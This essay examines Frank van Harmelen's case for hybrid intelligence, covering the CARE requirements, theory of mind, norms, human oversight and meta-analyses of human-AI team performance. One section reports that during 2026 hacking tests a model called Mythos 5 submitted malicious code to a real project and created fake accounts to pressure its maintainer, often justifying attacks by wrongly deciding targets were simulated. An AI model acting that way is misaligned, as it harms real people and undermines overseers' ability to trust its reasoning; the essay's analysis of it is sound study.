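# Frank van Harmelen's case for AI that augments rather than replaces humans

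## The argument for partnership and where van Harmelen makes it

Frank van Harmelen is a computer scientist at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) Amsterdam who argues that AI should work alongside people rather than replace them. He calls the combination hybrid intelligence. He is a professor of knowledge representation and reasoning, the branch of AI concerned with writing down facts and rules in a form from which a computer can draw conclusions. He is known as a founder of the Semantic Web, an effort to put data online in a form that machines can interpret, and he co-developed OWL, a language for defining concepts and the relations between them. More recently he has turned to neuro-symbolic AI, an attempt to combine explicit facts and rules with neural networks, which learn from examples.

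Van Harmelen helped set up the Hybrid Intelligence Centre, which started work in January 2020, and was its first director. The Dutch education ministry granted it €20 million over ten years, according to Amsterdam Data Science's *Hybrid Intelligence Centre Launched*. Six Dutch universities took part at first, and there are now seven. Van Harmelen no longer seems to run the Centre. According to the news page of his research group at VU Amsterdam, Catholijn Jonker of TU Delft joined the university in July 2025, for one day a week, to lead it. She is listed as its coordinator in the biography that accompanies a conference talk by Jonker (2025). She and van Harmelen co-host a podcast, Hybrid Society.

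### What hybrid intelligence means

The Centre laid out its programme in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence* (Akata, Balliet and colleagues, 2020), a journal article with 26 authors, including van Harmelen. The article defines hybrid intelligence as a combination of human and machine intelligence that augments people's abilities instead of replacing them, and achieves goals "unreachable by either humans or machines alone". Augmentation here means using AI to extend what people can do while they still take part in the task, whereas replacement means using AI to do the task without the people who used to do it.

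The clause about unreachable goals sets a demanding standard. Software that helps a radiologist get through twice as many scans is useful but doesn't meet it, because the hospital could have reached the same goal by hiring a second radiologist. Van Harmelen usually asks for less. In *The next step for artificial intelligence*, a June 2020 interview in Innovation Origins, he describes teams of people and AI systems "that together are better than each separately". This weaker standard, complementarity, requires only that the team do better than its best member would alone, which is easier to test.

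The agenda's account of what was going wrong in 2020 adds two ideas, alignment and human oversight. The agenda criticises companies for releasing AI systems that weren't designed for fairness, accountability or transparency, and links this to fake news, ethnic violence and the manipulation of elections. It calls the problem a "lack of alignment with human values", where alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people intend or value. It also warns that users may overestimate a system that is expert in a very narrow range and use it outside that range, so it calls for keeping human experts in the loop. This is a case for human oversight, meaning people's ability to understand, check, correct and stop what an AI system does.

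These ideas are older than the work in Amsterdam. In 1960 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider described a "man-computer symbiosis" in which people would set the goals and machines would do the routine work that prepares decisions. Two years later the engineer Douglas Engelbart wrote a report called *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a phrase that reappears in the subtitle of the 2020 agenda. Other researchers had already used the term "hybrid intelligence". *The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ece Kamar from 2016 and by Dominik Dellermann and colleagues from 2019. In a September 2023 interview with Ammodo, *Frank van Harmelen on how humans and machines can work together successfully*, van Harmelen calls the Centre a pioneer in scale, but adds that good ideas often arise in several places at once and mentions similar work in Germany and at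 Stanford.

### The argument in steps

Van Harmelen's argument is spread across essays, slides and interviews, and he does not number its steps. In order, they are roughly as follows.

1. Replacing people is "socially unattractive". The phrase comes from van Harmelen's *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence*, an essay of April 2020, where he asserts it without argument. The June 2020 interview gives a hint of what he has in mind: once cars drive themselves, Uber can send all its drivers away.
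2. Human and machine intelligence differ in kind. The essay compares them to two sorts of flight. Birds and aeroplanes both fly, by very different means, and someone who tries to swap one intelligence for the other may end up forcing a round peg into a square hole.
3. People need help. In the slides of a keynote, van Harmelen (2020), in *Hybrid Intelligence*, sets a list of large problems (pandemics, climate change, scarce resources, eroding democratic institutions) beside the mental habits that get in the way of solving them, such as poor handling of probabilities, short-termism and confirmation bias. The research agenda adds limited attention and short-term memory. His everyday example is the newspaper. People read the papers they already agree with, and a machine might compare all of them more evenly.
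4. Machines lack context, purpose and norms. The same slides describe AI as strong on narrow tasks and weak outside its training data, as when face-recognition software has learned only from white faces. It is also unaware, he writes, of norms and values, of the reason for a computation and of its context. A system can analyse an X-ray very well without knowing whether the patient is old or young, or even ill.
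5. So people and machines should work in teams, each covering the other's weaknesses. This is how he put it in a talk of June 2022, which Amsterdam Economic Board's *Why don't humans and machines get along?* reports.

To work in the team described in step 5, a machine must be collaborative, adaptive, responsible and explainable, which the programme abbreviates as CARE. These requirements include some theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent knows, believes and wants.

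### What changed between 2020 and 2025

The core of van Harmelen's argument has barely changed. The peg and the hole appear in the April 2020 essay, the June 2020 interview and the 2022 talk. A later set of his slides, also titled *Hybrid Intelligence* and from around the Centre's fifth year, opens with the same three failed forecasts about radiologists and self-driving cars as the 2020 keynote.

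Van Harmelen became firmer about the difference between human and machine intelligence. In the essay he wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that they would be very different, and that they "could be" as different as the two kinds of flight. By June 2020 he said without hedging that they were very different. In 2022 he said the idea that AI would imitate and replace people made "no sense anymore". In the 2023 interview he called it outdated to think that machine intelligence will eventually equal human intelligence, and he also gave up human intelligence as the benchmark. He said the field can make progress without a definition of intelligence, just as biology has no single definition of life.

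Van Harmelen put the argument most boldly in October 2024, in remarks to the newspaper *de Volkskrant*. Stichting VU's *F. van Harmelen and F. Hermans on dangers and possibilities of AI* (2024) gives them in English: "Machine intelligence will not exceed human intelligence, it will be different." In context, this looks more like a point about how we measure intelligence than a prediction about the limits of machines. He says it is simplistic to speak of one sort of intelligence and compare everything to it, and that machines will surpass humans in certain ways "and vice versa".

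It seems right that "exceed" has no overall meaning if there is no single scale. But a machine could still be ahead on every scale that matters for a given job, or on all scales. The words "and vice versa" rule that out, and this is a prediction that the point about measurement doesn't support.

It is an odd bet for him, because over the same years he became less willing to predict anything. In 2023 he joked that he had stopped forecasting after failing to see ChatGPT coming. In *How can we collaborate better with artificial intelligence?*, an undated VU Amsterdam article from about halfway through the programme, he says that he has never seen developments move so fast in some 40 years in the field, and that he doesn't know what the future of human-AI collaboration looks like.

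His list of what machines can't do has also changed. In 2020 it was context, goals and norms. In 2023 he credited people with empathy and a feel for subtle context, and computers with perfect memory and impartiality. That impartiality is hard to reconcile with his warning, later in the same interview, that ChatGPT can reproduce discrimination from its training data. In the halfway article he said machines lacked the ability to come up with hypotheses and devise experiments, but allowed that AI might one day do those too. By July 2026 Fourati and colleagues named scientific discovery and mathematics among the domains in which AI systems had recently widened their range.

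VU Amsterdam's *Frank van Harmelen in the Knowledge Graph Insights podcast* (2025) excerpts his May 2025 interview. In it, van Harmelen admits that responsible behaviour, meaning a set of norms shared by a whole team, has been perhaps the hardest part of the programme to turn into working software. He also gives the plainest statement of his position, that everyone who works on AI should remember that its purpose is "to collaborate with people and not to replace us". His emphasis here is mainly on what people who work on AI should do, whereas in 2020 he put more weight on the claim that replacement makes little scientific sense.

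### Whether difference leads to partnership

Van Harmelen compares aeroplanes with birds to show that human and artificial intelligence are not interchangeable. But an aeroplane carries hundreds of people across an ocean without any help from birds, so the comparison is also an example of a different kind of thing doing a whole job alone. He does not address this objection in the essay.

I think van Harmelen's critics could fairly object that he tends to mention imitation and replacement together, although they are separate matters.

 

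The point about the peg and the hole counts against building machines that think as people do, but it has little bearing on whether machines can replace people, because a machine can do a person's job without thinking the same way. Pocket calculators, for example, took over the work of clerks who did sums by hand, though they calculate differently. In the 2022 talk van Harmelen also says that writing, printing, the steam engine and the computer never replaced humans but expanded what they could do. That is true of humanity as a whole but not of many particular workers, such as the people whose occupation was called "computer" before the machine was.

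A toy model, which is not van Harmelen's, shows what complementarity would require. Suppose the value of a job is the sum of the values of its parts, and on part *i* a person achieves *h*ᵢ and a machine achieves *m*ᵢ. A team gives each part to whichever does it better, but loses *c* in value to explaining, checking and handing over. The team beats the machine alone only if the person's leads (*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ), summed over the parts the person does better, exceed *c*. It beats the person alone only if the machine's leads, summed the same way, also exceed *c*.

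In an invented example, a machine and a person read a patient's scan. The machine scores 9 at finding patterns and 5 at judging what they mean for this patient, for a total of 14. The person scores 6 and 8, also a total of 14. If each does the part they are better at, and working together takes away 1 point, the team scores 9 + 8 − 1 = 16, more than either alone. If the machine is then given the patient's full record and its judgement score rises to 7.5, it scores 16.5 alone, while the team still scores 16. The team has lost its advantage, even though the person is still better at judgement and the two intelligences may be as different as before.

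Step 2 therefore can't support the conclusion, so steps 3 and 4 must, and step 4 describes machines at a particular date. The Centre's own research is also trying to make step 4 less true by developing machines that grasp context, respect norms and keep track of what their teammates want. In June 2020 van Harmelen hoped that within five years a computer would earn co-authorship of a scientific article by helping with every step, including thinking up the research questions. Success of that kind would reduce the person's advantage over the machine. It might also make working together easier, because people can more easily exchange work with a machine that explains itself and anticipates its partner. Which effect is larger will vary by job and has to be measured.

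### A choice about what AI is for

Van Harmelen could accept all of this and keep his conclusion, because part of it concerns what people should let machines decide, rather than what machines will be able to do. The research agenda says that "we do not want to be ruled by machines and their decisions". In June 2020 he said that people should not leave final decisions to machines, even machines that suffer less from human biases. On this reading the aeroplane is irrelevant, because people might decide not to hand over a job even if a machine could do all of it.

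That leaves two claims. The empirical one is that teams of people and machines do better than either alone, over a wide range of work and for a long time to come. Experiments can provide evidence against it. The value claim is that AI ought to extend what people do and keep them in the task. Benchmark results can't refute this claim, but it needs its own defence. If a machine alone diagnosed more accurately than any team, insisting on the team would harm some patients. Neither the 2020 essay nor the 2023 interview indicates how much accuracy van Harmelen would give up to keep people involved. He can easily pass over the question as long as he believes the empirical claim, because then the team he prefers also performs better.

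Fourati and colleagues separate these strands more carefully, and they add one that is missing from his argument. They ask why people should go on taking part in work as AI improves, and they offer three grounds:

- Complementarity, where people contribute something that the AI lacks. They cite the 2020 research agenda in this connection. They don't think this ground is decisive in the long run, since a machine may reproduce the useful human ability or get the same result by other means.
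- The value of taking part. A physician may need to authorise a treatment because the responsibility stays with the physician, and a student works through a proof in order to learn. This ground survives better AI, provided people go on caring about participation.
- What they call target emergence. In some tasks nobody has fully settled what would count as success before the work begins, and people find out by reacting to drafts and options. Someone may start out weighing quality and cost equally, see that the cost hardly varies between the options, and decide to care more about quality.

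Steps 3 and 4 of van Harmelen's argument belong under the first ground and step 1 under the second. He supports steps 3 and 4 in the most detail, but Fourati and colleagues expect them to weaken, and he asserts step 1, which should last, in a phrase.

The third ground would help him, since it depends neither on machines staying weak nor on people valuing participation for its own sake. But it applies only to tasks with an unsettled target. Fourati and colleagues also restrict it to targets that rest on a person's own continuing judgement, which assumes some of the human role from the start. It also requires very little participation, since by their account involvement can range from occasional approval to sustained collaboration. A client who picks one of two machine-made designs has helped to form the target, even if the designers who used to do the drawing have all lost their jobs.

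## Shared goals, norms, values and human oversight in a human-AI team

Van Harmelen argues that partnership between humans and AI raises problems that automation doesn't. A system that automates a job has to match the results of the people who now do it, and it can do so without any information about who they are or what they are trying to do. In podcast excerpts that VU Amsterdam published in May 2025, he gives the example of theory of mind, a research question that "you suddenly have to start asking" once the aim is collaboration.

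Akata and colleagues give another example in the 2020 research agenda. Engineers' methods for dividing work among several programs and tracking a common plan may break down in a hybrid team of people and AI systems, because people react differently from programs to unexpected events and won't always take orders from them. The researchers therefore want to go beyond "human-in-the-loop" machine learning, in which people guide or correct a system as it learns, to reciprocity, in which people and machines each respond to what the other does.

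### What CARE asks for

Each letter of CARE stands for a set of research problems.

- Collaborative systems have to negotiate, agree on plans, delegate, and read gestures and facial expressions as well as words.
- Adaptive systems have to keep learning on the job. Teams change members, preferences shift and resources run out, so builders can't fix a system's abilities before it starts work.
- Responsible systems have to act within the law and within the norms and values of the people around them. Norms are rules about acceptable conduct in a group, and values are what its members hold important.
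- Explainable systems have to make their goals, strategies and picture of the situation clear to their teammates.

These overlap and sometimes conflict. A system that learns every day can explain last Tuesday's decision only if it has kept a record of what it had learned by then. Akata and colleagues therefore want the system's architecture to track changes in what it has learned.

### Who knows what

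Theory of mind comes in orders, and each order adds one more mind to the chain. In an invented example, a surgeon is repairing two nerves while a robotic microscope holds the view. The written plan puts the upper nerve first. Partway through the operation, she decides to start with the lower one and silently reaches for the instruments she needs there.

- A microscope with no theory of mind (order zero) has only the plan and the facts of the operation. It turns to the upper nerve, and she loses sight of her work.
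- First-order theory of mind covers what she believes. From her reach, the microscope infers that she takes the lower nerve to be next, whatever the plan says, and it turns there.
- Second-order theory of mind covers what she believes about the microscope. She doesn't know that it has noticed. She thinks it still expects the upper nerve, so she tells it to turn 10 degrees to the right. It has already turned, and now it goes 10 degrees too far. A second-order microscope would anticipate the command and announce its move first.

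If *q* is "the lower nerve is next", the first-order microscope represents Bel(surgeon, *q*), and the second-order one also represents Bel(surgeon, Bel(microscope, not *q*)). Real equipment can lack even the first-order representation. In slides by van Harmelen, a surgeon complains that his robotic microscope doesn't know his plan.

A good partner needs to share a goal with its human teammate, because theory of mind alone does not make a system cooperative. Akata and colleagues cite simulations in which second-order theory of mind helps software agents compete as well as cooperate. A machine that tracks what a surgeon thinks it knows can avoid surprising her, but it could also use that ability to mislead her.

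### Where shared goals come from

Akata and colleagues describe mixed teams that pursue "shared goals", which they treat as something a team works out and revises. Their open questions include which models of negotiation and agreement suit such a team, and how its members can use shared experience to resolve conflicts and adjust their goals.

One technique they mention is multi-objective learning, in which a system keeps a separate score for each thing people care about instead of a single total. Their health care scenario has a robot dog that keeps a teenage leukaemia patient company in hospital, explains medical terms and monitors the patient's mood. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the dog can explain a procedure in two ways. The full explanation scores 9 for completeness and 3 for calm, and the simple one scores 5 and 8. If completeness is weighted 0.7 and calm 0.3, the full explanation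 wins by 7.2 to 5.9. If the weights are reversed, the simple one wins by 7.1 to 4.8. When preferences change, the dog can switch without relearning everything.

The arithmetic doesn't determine whose weights to use. The patient may want to know everything, the parents may want calm, and the oncologist may need the patient to understand enough to consent. Until they settle their differences, they have no shared goal, and a machine that optimises for one of them favours that person over the others. The agenda acknowledges the need for negotiation but doesn't specify who should take part or what happens if they can't agree.

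### Ethics in design and ethics by design

The agenda distinguishes two ways of making a system responsible. Ethics in design means that the people building the system take ethical, legal and social considerations into account during development, verify what the finished system will and won't do, and measure how well it performs. Ethics by design means giving the system itself the ability to reason about the ethical and legal consequences of its decisions.

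In another of the agenda's scenarios, a virtual assistant in a pharmaceutical laboratory searches the literature and emails researchers who wrote relevant papers, leaving out anyone who works for a competitor. Akata and colleagues don't specify how it knows to do this. Under ethics in design, its builders could consult the laboratory, learn that it values confidentiality, and block a list of companies. Under ethics by design, the assistant would work out for itself that a university professor who consults for a rival is also a risk. The blocklist would miss the professor, but it is easier to check.

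The agenda describes several methods, which a builder could combine.

Builders can constrain a learning system by writing explicit symbolic rules, building the constraints into the reward from which it learns, or limiting what it may try out while learning. If a norm is only part of the reward, a system that maximises reward will break it when doing so loses 6 points but gains 10. An explicit prohibition can't be outweighed like this, but someone has to write it. The agenda describes this difficulty in legal software, which has worked well for tax and social benefit law. A person still has to interpret the facts of each case for such a system, and entering enough expert knowledge by hand has long been a bottleneck.

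In "design for values", designers first identify what each group of stakeholders considers important, then try to reconcile the conflicts and turn the results into requirements. Akata and colleagues concede that turning abstract values into concrete requirements needs more research. For example, "privacy" might mean that the robot dog stores nothing, or that it stores the patient's questions and hides them from the parents.

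People can also state their norms and values while the system is running, so that its ethical decisions come out of the interaction. The paper recommends this mainly for personal and intimate technologies, where the right support depends heavily on context. It fits one user better than a team, since two teammates may state opposite norms. The paper also observes that most work on AI and ethics neglects the collective side of interaction, the side a hybrid team needs most.

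In his 2023 interview with Ammodo, van Harmelen also suggests that computers could learn the unspoken rules of human conduct, such as letting the other person finish talking, by analysing thousands of novels. He notes that a model trained on Chinese literature would learn different patterns from one trained on Western literature. Another difficulty is that novels are full of betrayal and murder, so a system that learns from them how people behave still has to learn which behaviour people approve of.

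### Adaptivity against safety

Akata and colleagues see an "inherent tension" between a system's ability to adapt and people's wish for it to be safe and reliable. The system must adapt to be of much use in a changing team, but it may then drift into behavior that nobody would have approved at the start. They therefore propose constraining what it can learn.

Such a constraint can weaken even if nobody edits it. The rule "Do not write to competitors" depends on what the assistant counts as a competitor. If that changes after a year of new data, the same rule will permit different emails. The people who check the system therefore have to examine its learned concepts as well as its rules, and keep doing so after deployment.

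### The hardest letter

By 2025 van Harmelen thought the field was making progress on collaboration, adaptation and explanation but lagging on responsibility. In the podcast he says the difficulty of responsibility is no reason to drop it. He calls it a strength of European AI. In contrast, he says, big tech dominates the debate in America and a centralist government dominates it in China. This contrast is about who leads the debate, and he offers no evidence that European systems behave better. It is also rather broad, since in 2023 he named a Stanford centre as doing work similar to his own.

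Van Harmelen's "sandwich" design, with language models at both ends, offers one way to make norms concrete. If the middle layer consists of explicit knowledge and rules, people can read the norms there and correct them. The language models remain a weak point. A rule against contacting competitors has no effect if the first model fails to identify the addressee as a competitor, or if the last one writes something the rules didn't allow.

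Language models also complicate van Harmelen's 2020 claim that machines are unaware of norms and values. In July 2026, while the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking abilities of AI models, some of the models took unsanctioned actions against real people outside the test. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

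Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation. The model frequently attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, giving invalid justifications. They found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

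The claim that machines have no awareness of norms doesn't fit this evidence well, because a model that can pick out the harmful act when asked has some grasp of the norm. Van Harmelen could reasonably reply that a sense of norms is supposed to guide conduct, and here it didn't. But people also break rules they know, so this failure doesn't show that the model is unaware of the norm. It seems better to say that stating a norm and acting on it are separate abilities, and that a system can be much better at the first than the second. The evidence comes from hacking tests, so it doesn't show how wide the gap is in other settings, such as a hospital team.

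The practical lesson for CARE is to test what a system does, since asking whether it understands the team's norms tells a builder little about how it will act. This problem most affects the method of letting users state norms at runtime, which assumes that a system will follow a norm once a user has stated it.

### Explanations for a partner and for an overseer

One of van Harmelen's slides is headed "Justifications, (not: explanation)". The agenda draws a related distinction, noting that early work on expert systems aimed for more than a trace of the program's steps. A trace records how the system reached its answer, while a justification gives reasons for accepting it. Van Harmelen's example of a useless trace comes from AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. The only explanation available for one of its moves is an incomprehensible list of numbers.

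Akata and colleagues add that everyday explanations are contrastive, meaning that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. They are also selective, naming one or two causes out of many, and they depend on what the speaker thinks the listener already believes, which requires theory of mind. Suppose the microscope turns to the upper nerve, and the surgeon asks why it didn't choose the lower one. "The clamp has cut off the blood supply up here for too long" is a good answer because it is short, addresses her question, and gives her something she can act on.

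Plausible reasons are often enough for a person working with a machine, but a person overseeing it needs to know why it actually acted. The clamp may be a good reason to turn the microscope even if it had nothing to do with why the microscope turned. Akata and colleagues note that many earlier studies of explanation looked at how users respond, but not at whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes the decision the algorithm actually made. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor.

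The roles of partner and overseer also differ in the attention and distance they require. Partners rely on each other, and the surgeon benefits from the microscope because she can watch the stitch instead of the machine. Oversight uses up the attention this saves, and it also requires some distance from the system. The agenda calls for AI partners that understand reciprocity and other social traits, and that use this understanding to encourage people to cooperate. This may make the system more pleasant to work with, but it also gives the system some influence over the person who is supposed to check it.

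The agenda argues for keeping experts in the loop for a narrower reason, which is to stop people from using a system beyond its competence. It notes that organisations as well as individuals can overestimate a system. A radiologist may see that the software is not competent to read children's scans but have no authority to withdraw it if the hospital's management bought it for that purpose. To oversee the software, she would need the power to refuse its use as well as her expertise.

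### When the team disagrees

Akata and colleagues want machines that "challenge our thinking" but do not want machines' decisions to rule people. This implies a partner that argues with people and then defers to their decision, though the researchers don't specify how in their agenda. If the surgeon hears about the clamp and still wants the lower nerve, the microscope could turn as she asks, turn and alert the anaesthetist, or refuse. Only the first option leaves the decision wholly with her, and if she is wrong, the patient suffers. Alignment researchers study part of this problem as corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction.

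In *What if AI has a True Purpose?*, a Hybrid Society podcast episode from March 2026, Jonker says people have to make "our own decisions about our own lives". She is discussing a chatbot by Selene Báez Santamaría of VU Amsterdam, which records who said what, looks for gaps and contradictions, and asks about them. It stores its memory as an explicit graph, so people can trace an item to its source or delete it. It treats every statement as an opinion and leaves the conclusions to the user. Because it takes no position of its own, it avoids most disagreements with the user. The microscope can't do the same, since it has to point somewhere. Jonker's principle also gives less guidance in an operating theatre, where the life at stake is that of a patient under anaesthetic.

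### Oversight from outside the team

Van Harmelen's later remarks concern companies and governments more than teammates. In VU Amsterdam's *Frank van Harmelen in Nieuwsuur* (2023), he says that regulation has to come first and that chatbots aren't ready for the general public. He compares them to a new medicine that doctors give to a couple of hundred million patients without knowing exactly whom it can cure or why it works. He also objects that companies won't disclose how they train their models. He returns to the medicine comparison in VU Amsterdam's *The Open AI party is over, for now* (2025), saying that OpenAI sells its technology aggressively while the implications remain unclear, and that nobody would tolerate this from a pharmaceutical company.

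He was more tentative about AI that acts on its own initiative. In September 2023 he told Ammodo that ChatGPT only responded to questions, but that experiments with more independent systems raised the question of whether responsible development needs regulation. He pointed to biology, which already has restrictions on human cloning and genetically modified food. The July 2026 incident makes his question more pressing, because nobody had asked Mythos 5 to pressure a real maintainer.

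Rules of this kind would give a hybrid team an overseer who doesn't depend on the machine for daily work, which the team otherwise lacks. The 2020 agenda lists several legal tools, including strict liability for manufacturers, a reversed burden of proof and compulsory certification. Certification is the closest to van Harmelen's comparison with medicine, but it runs into the tension between adaptivity and safety. A pill's formula stays the same after approval, whereas the AI partner he wants keeps learning from its team, so its certificate may be out of date within months.

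## What experiments, forecasts and working systems show

To find out whether a team beats its best member, a researcher needs the person's, the machine's and the team's scores on the same task. Van Harmelen rarely has all three. In his talks he relies on simulations, an experiment in training software, one surgeon's experience and some failed forecasts. These can support narrower claims. Other researchers have measured all three scores, and on average their results count against his case.

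### Simulated players who model each other

As evidence for theory of mind, van Harmelen cites *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013), in which de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij simulated software players competing in rock-paper-scissors, two five-move variants of it, and a bidding game with numbered tokens. All four games are zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player who moves at random breaks even on average, and the only way to do better is to find a pattern in the opponent's play.

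Suppose both players have just chosen rock. A zero-order player expects his opponent to repeat her move, so he plays paper. A first-order player thinks she expects him to repeat rock and will play paper, so he plays scissors. A second-order player thinks she expects him to play paper and will play scissors, so he plays rock.

These expectations are probabilities that the program updates after every round. If the opponent has just played paper, the estimate *b* that she will play it again becomes (1 − λ)*b* + λ, where λ is the program's learning speed. With λ = 0.6, an estimate of 30% rises to 72%. The program also tracks how well each order of reasoning has predicted her moves, and it can switch to a lower order that works better.

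First- and second-order players clearly beat opponents one order below them. Third-order players barely did, and a fourth order helped only in special circumstances. In rock-paper-scissors, this drop-off could be an artefact, because a third-order player in the example above ends up back at paper, like the zero-order player. But higher orders also brought diminishing returns in the games with five moves.

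In his slides, van Harmelen cites this paper for the broader claims that second-order theory of mind helps in competitive, cooperative and mixed situations, and that agents with deeper theory of mind give people better support in negotiations. The paper covers only competitive situations, and no people took part. De Weerd and colleagues left teamwork and negotiation to future work.

The negotiation claim fits a later study better. In *Negotiating with other minds* (2015), de Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij had 27 students trade coloured chips with software agents. Each side needed certain chips to cross a board towards a goal that the other side couldn't see. The students scored 60 points more than agents with no theory of mind, 50 points less than first-order agents, and about the same as second-order agents. Deals tended to be most efficient with second-order agents and least efficient with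 first-order ones.

This partly supports van Harmelen's case, because people reached good deals with a machine that modelled them well. But the agent was the students' trading partner, not their adviser, and played to maximise its own score, so it's a stretch to say it supported them. The first-order result also counts against any simple rule that more theory of mind is better for the person. *Training the use of theory of mind using artificial agents* comes a little closer to showing an agent supporting people. People who knew they were playing against second- and third-order agents reasoned more deeply and scored higher as a result, though again in a competitive game.

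### Training agents to cooperate

Van Harmelen's slides also feature a game called Space Cannons, which Verma and Acar introduced in *Learning to Cooperate with Human Evaluative Feedback and Demonstrations*, a 2022 conference paper. Two software agents each aim a cannon at descending spaceships. A ship takes 160 hits to destroy, which is very hard for one cannon alone. The agents learn by trial and error from a reward. If agent *i* lands a share *s*ᵢ of the hits on a ship, its reward is

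20 × *s*ᵢ × (1 − |*s*₁ − *s*₂|).

When the agents split the hits equally, each gets 10 points. When the split is 75 to 25, they get 7.5 and 2.5, which halves their combined reward. The game score therefore favours cooperation even before any human input.

In one version of the training, a volunteer watched and pressed a button whenever the agents seemed to be cooperating, which added 1 point to the reward. The agents played 150 games. Feedback during the first 10 or 20 games made little difference. Feedback during the first 30 or more helped, and during the first 60 it nearly doubled the average reward.

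In another version, the agents learned from recordings of two people playing. This helped modestly when half the training data came from the recordings and half from the agents' own play. Agents trained only on the recordings never learned to cooperate. Van Harmelen's slide ranks instruction above imitation, and imitation above the game score alone. That ranking is right for the mixed training, but the slide leaves out the failure of training on recordings alone.

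Because the experiment was controlled, it can show that human feedback caused the improvement, at least in this game. However, both teammates were machines, and the person was more like a coach. The experiment is evidence that people can teach machines to cooperate with each other, but it doesn't show whether the skill would carry over to a human partner.

### The surgeon and the microscope

Van Harmelen's slides feature Dalibor Vasilic, a surgeon at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and a robotic microscope with voice recognition and instrument tracking. When the hospital bought the microscope in 2020, Vasilic called the possibilities endless. By 2022 he was telling van Harmelen, "It doesn't adapt to me, I have to adapt to it."

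Cases like this are useful for finding problems that a specification sheet would not show. The microscope had the advertised abilities but still added to the surgeon's work, because he had to fit his operation around it. However, this is one surgeon's opinion of one device, with no measurements of time, errors or patients' recovery. It also describes the lack of a hybrid team. Vasilic goes on to ask whether hybrid intelligence could help build something better, and the case would support van Harmelen's argument more strongly if there were results from an improved microscope for comparison.

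### People, AI and both together

The broadest test is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many experiments. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that reported all three scores. From these they calculated 370 effect sizes using Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

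On the measures the experimenters used, combinations of people and AI did better on average than people alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The result depended heavily on which one was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the two together did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One team got both results with the same set-up. At classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%.

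Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine. That judgment matters because a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right and a person can overrule it. If the person corrects 5 of the 10 errors but changes 8 right answers to wrong ones, the team gets 87 right, fewer than the AI alone. If the person corrects the same 5 errors but changes only 2 right answers, the team gets 93.

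More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of its errors that the person rescues and *s* the share of its correct answers that the person spoils. The team beats the AI only if

*r*(1 − *a*) > *s* × *a*.

The careful person in the example has *r* = 5/10 and *s* = 2/90. If the AI improves to 98 right out of 100 while the person's rates stay the same, the person rescues 1 error, spoils about 2 correct answers, and brings the team down to about 97. At these rates, the person lowers the team's accuracy once the AI passes roughly 96%, because there are fewer errors left to catch and more correct answers to spoil.

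Counting cases this way treats all errors as equal. If the 5 corrected errors are missed tumours and the 8 new ones are false alarms, a hospital might reasonably prefer the team that gets 87 right. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about radiology and bail decisions, where people may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious mistakes.

### Whether the experiments tested the right kind of team

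Van Harmelen could fairly reply that the meta-analysis excludes tasks that a person or an AI can't do alone, because it needs scores for the person, the AI and the two together. It therefore tests complementarity but not the research agenda's stronger standard, which is achieving goals that neither could reach alone.

The teams were also very different from the ones he describes. In about 85% of the comparisons, participants chose from a fixed set of options, and usually the person and the AI each made the whole decision. Only three experiments assigned them separate parts of the task in advance. These showed a small gain (*g* = 0.22) that could easily be due to chance. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, also showed a small gain (*g* = 0.19). It wasn't statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was significantly better than the loss on decision tasks.

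Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-analysed the same experiments in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found that participants had little chance to learn. In a typical study, participants completed 30 trials in a single session without being told whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with such feedback.

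Some of the results bear on explainability, the E in CARE. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, the combination tended to do better (*g* = 0.30, though the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48). It seems plausible that explanations help mainly when people can learn how often such explanations are right. But this compares different studies, none of which varied the feedback itself, so other differences between them may account for the result.

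The evidence also poses a problem for van Harmelen's case. In three studies where Berger and colleagues could follow participants trial by trial, people learned to defer to a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. Learning this is sensible and reduces the loss, but a person who learns only to defer brings the team up to the AI's level and no higher.

Newer AI hasn't reversed the overall result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from 171 of 1,955 effect sizes, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. Studies that divided the labour between people and AI had better results, which fits van Harmelen's idea of a team,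 though this too is only a correlation. Because the analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, many of them probably tested models well behind the current ones.

Some teams do meet the standard. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared ways of managing stock in which a conventional planning algorithm's recommendation went to a person, to a language model, or to a language model and then a person. The last arrangement scored about 10% higher than the better of the other two. This is the clearest recent result here in favour of partnership, and unlike van Harmelen's own examples, it compares the team with the person and the model working separately.

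### Radiology and driving

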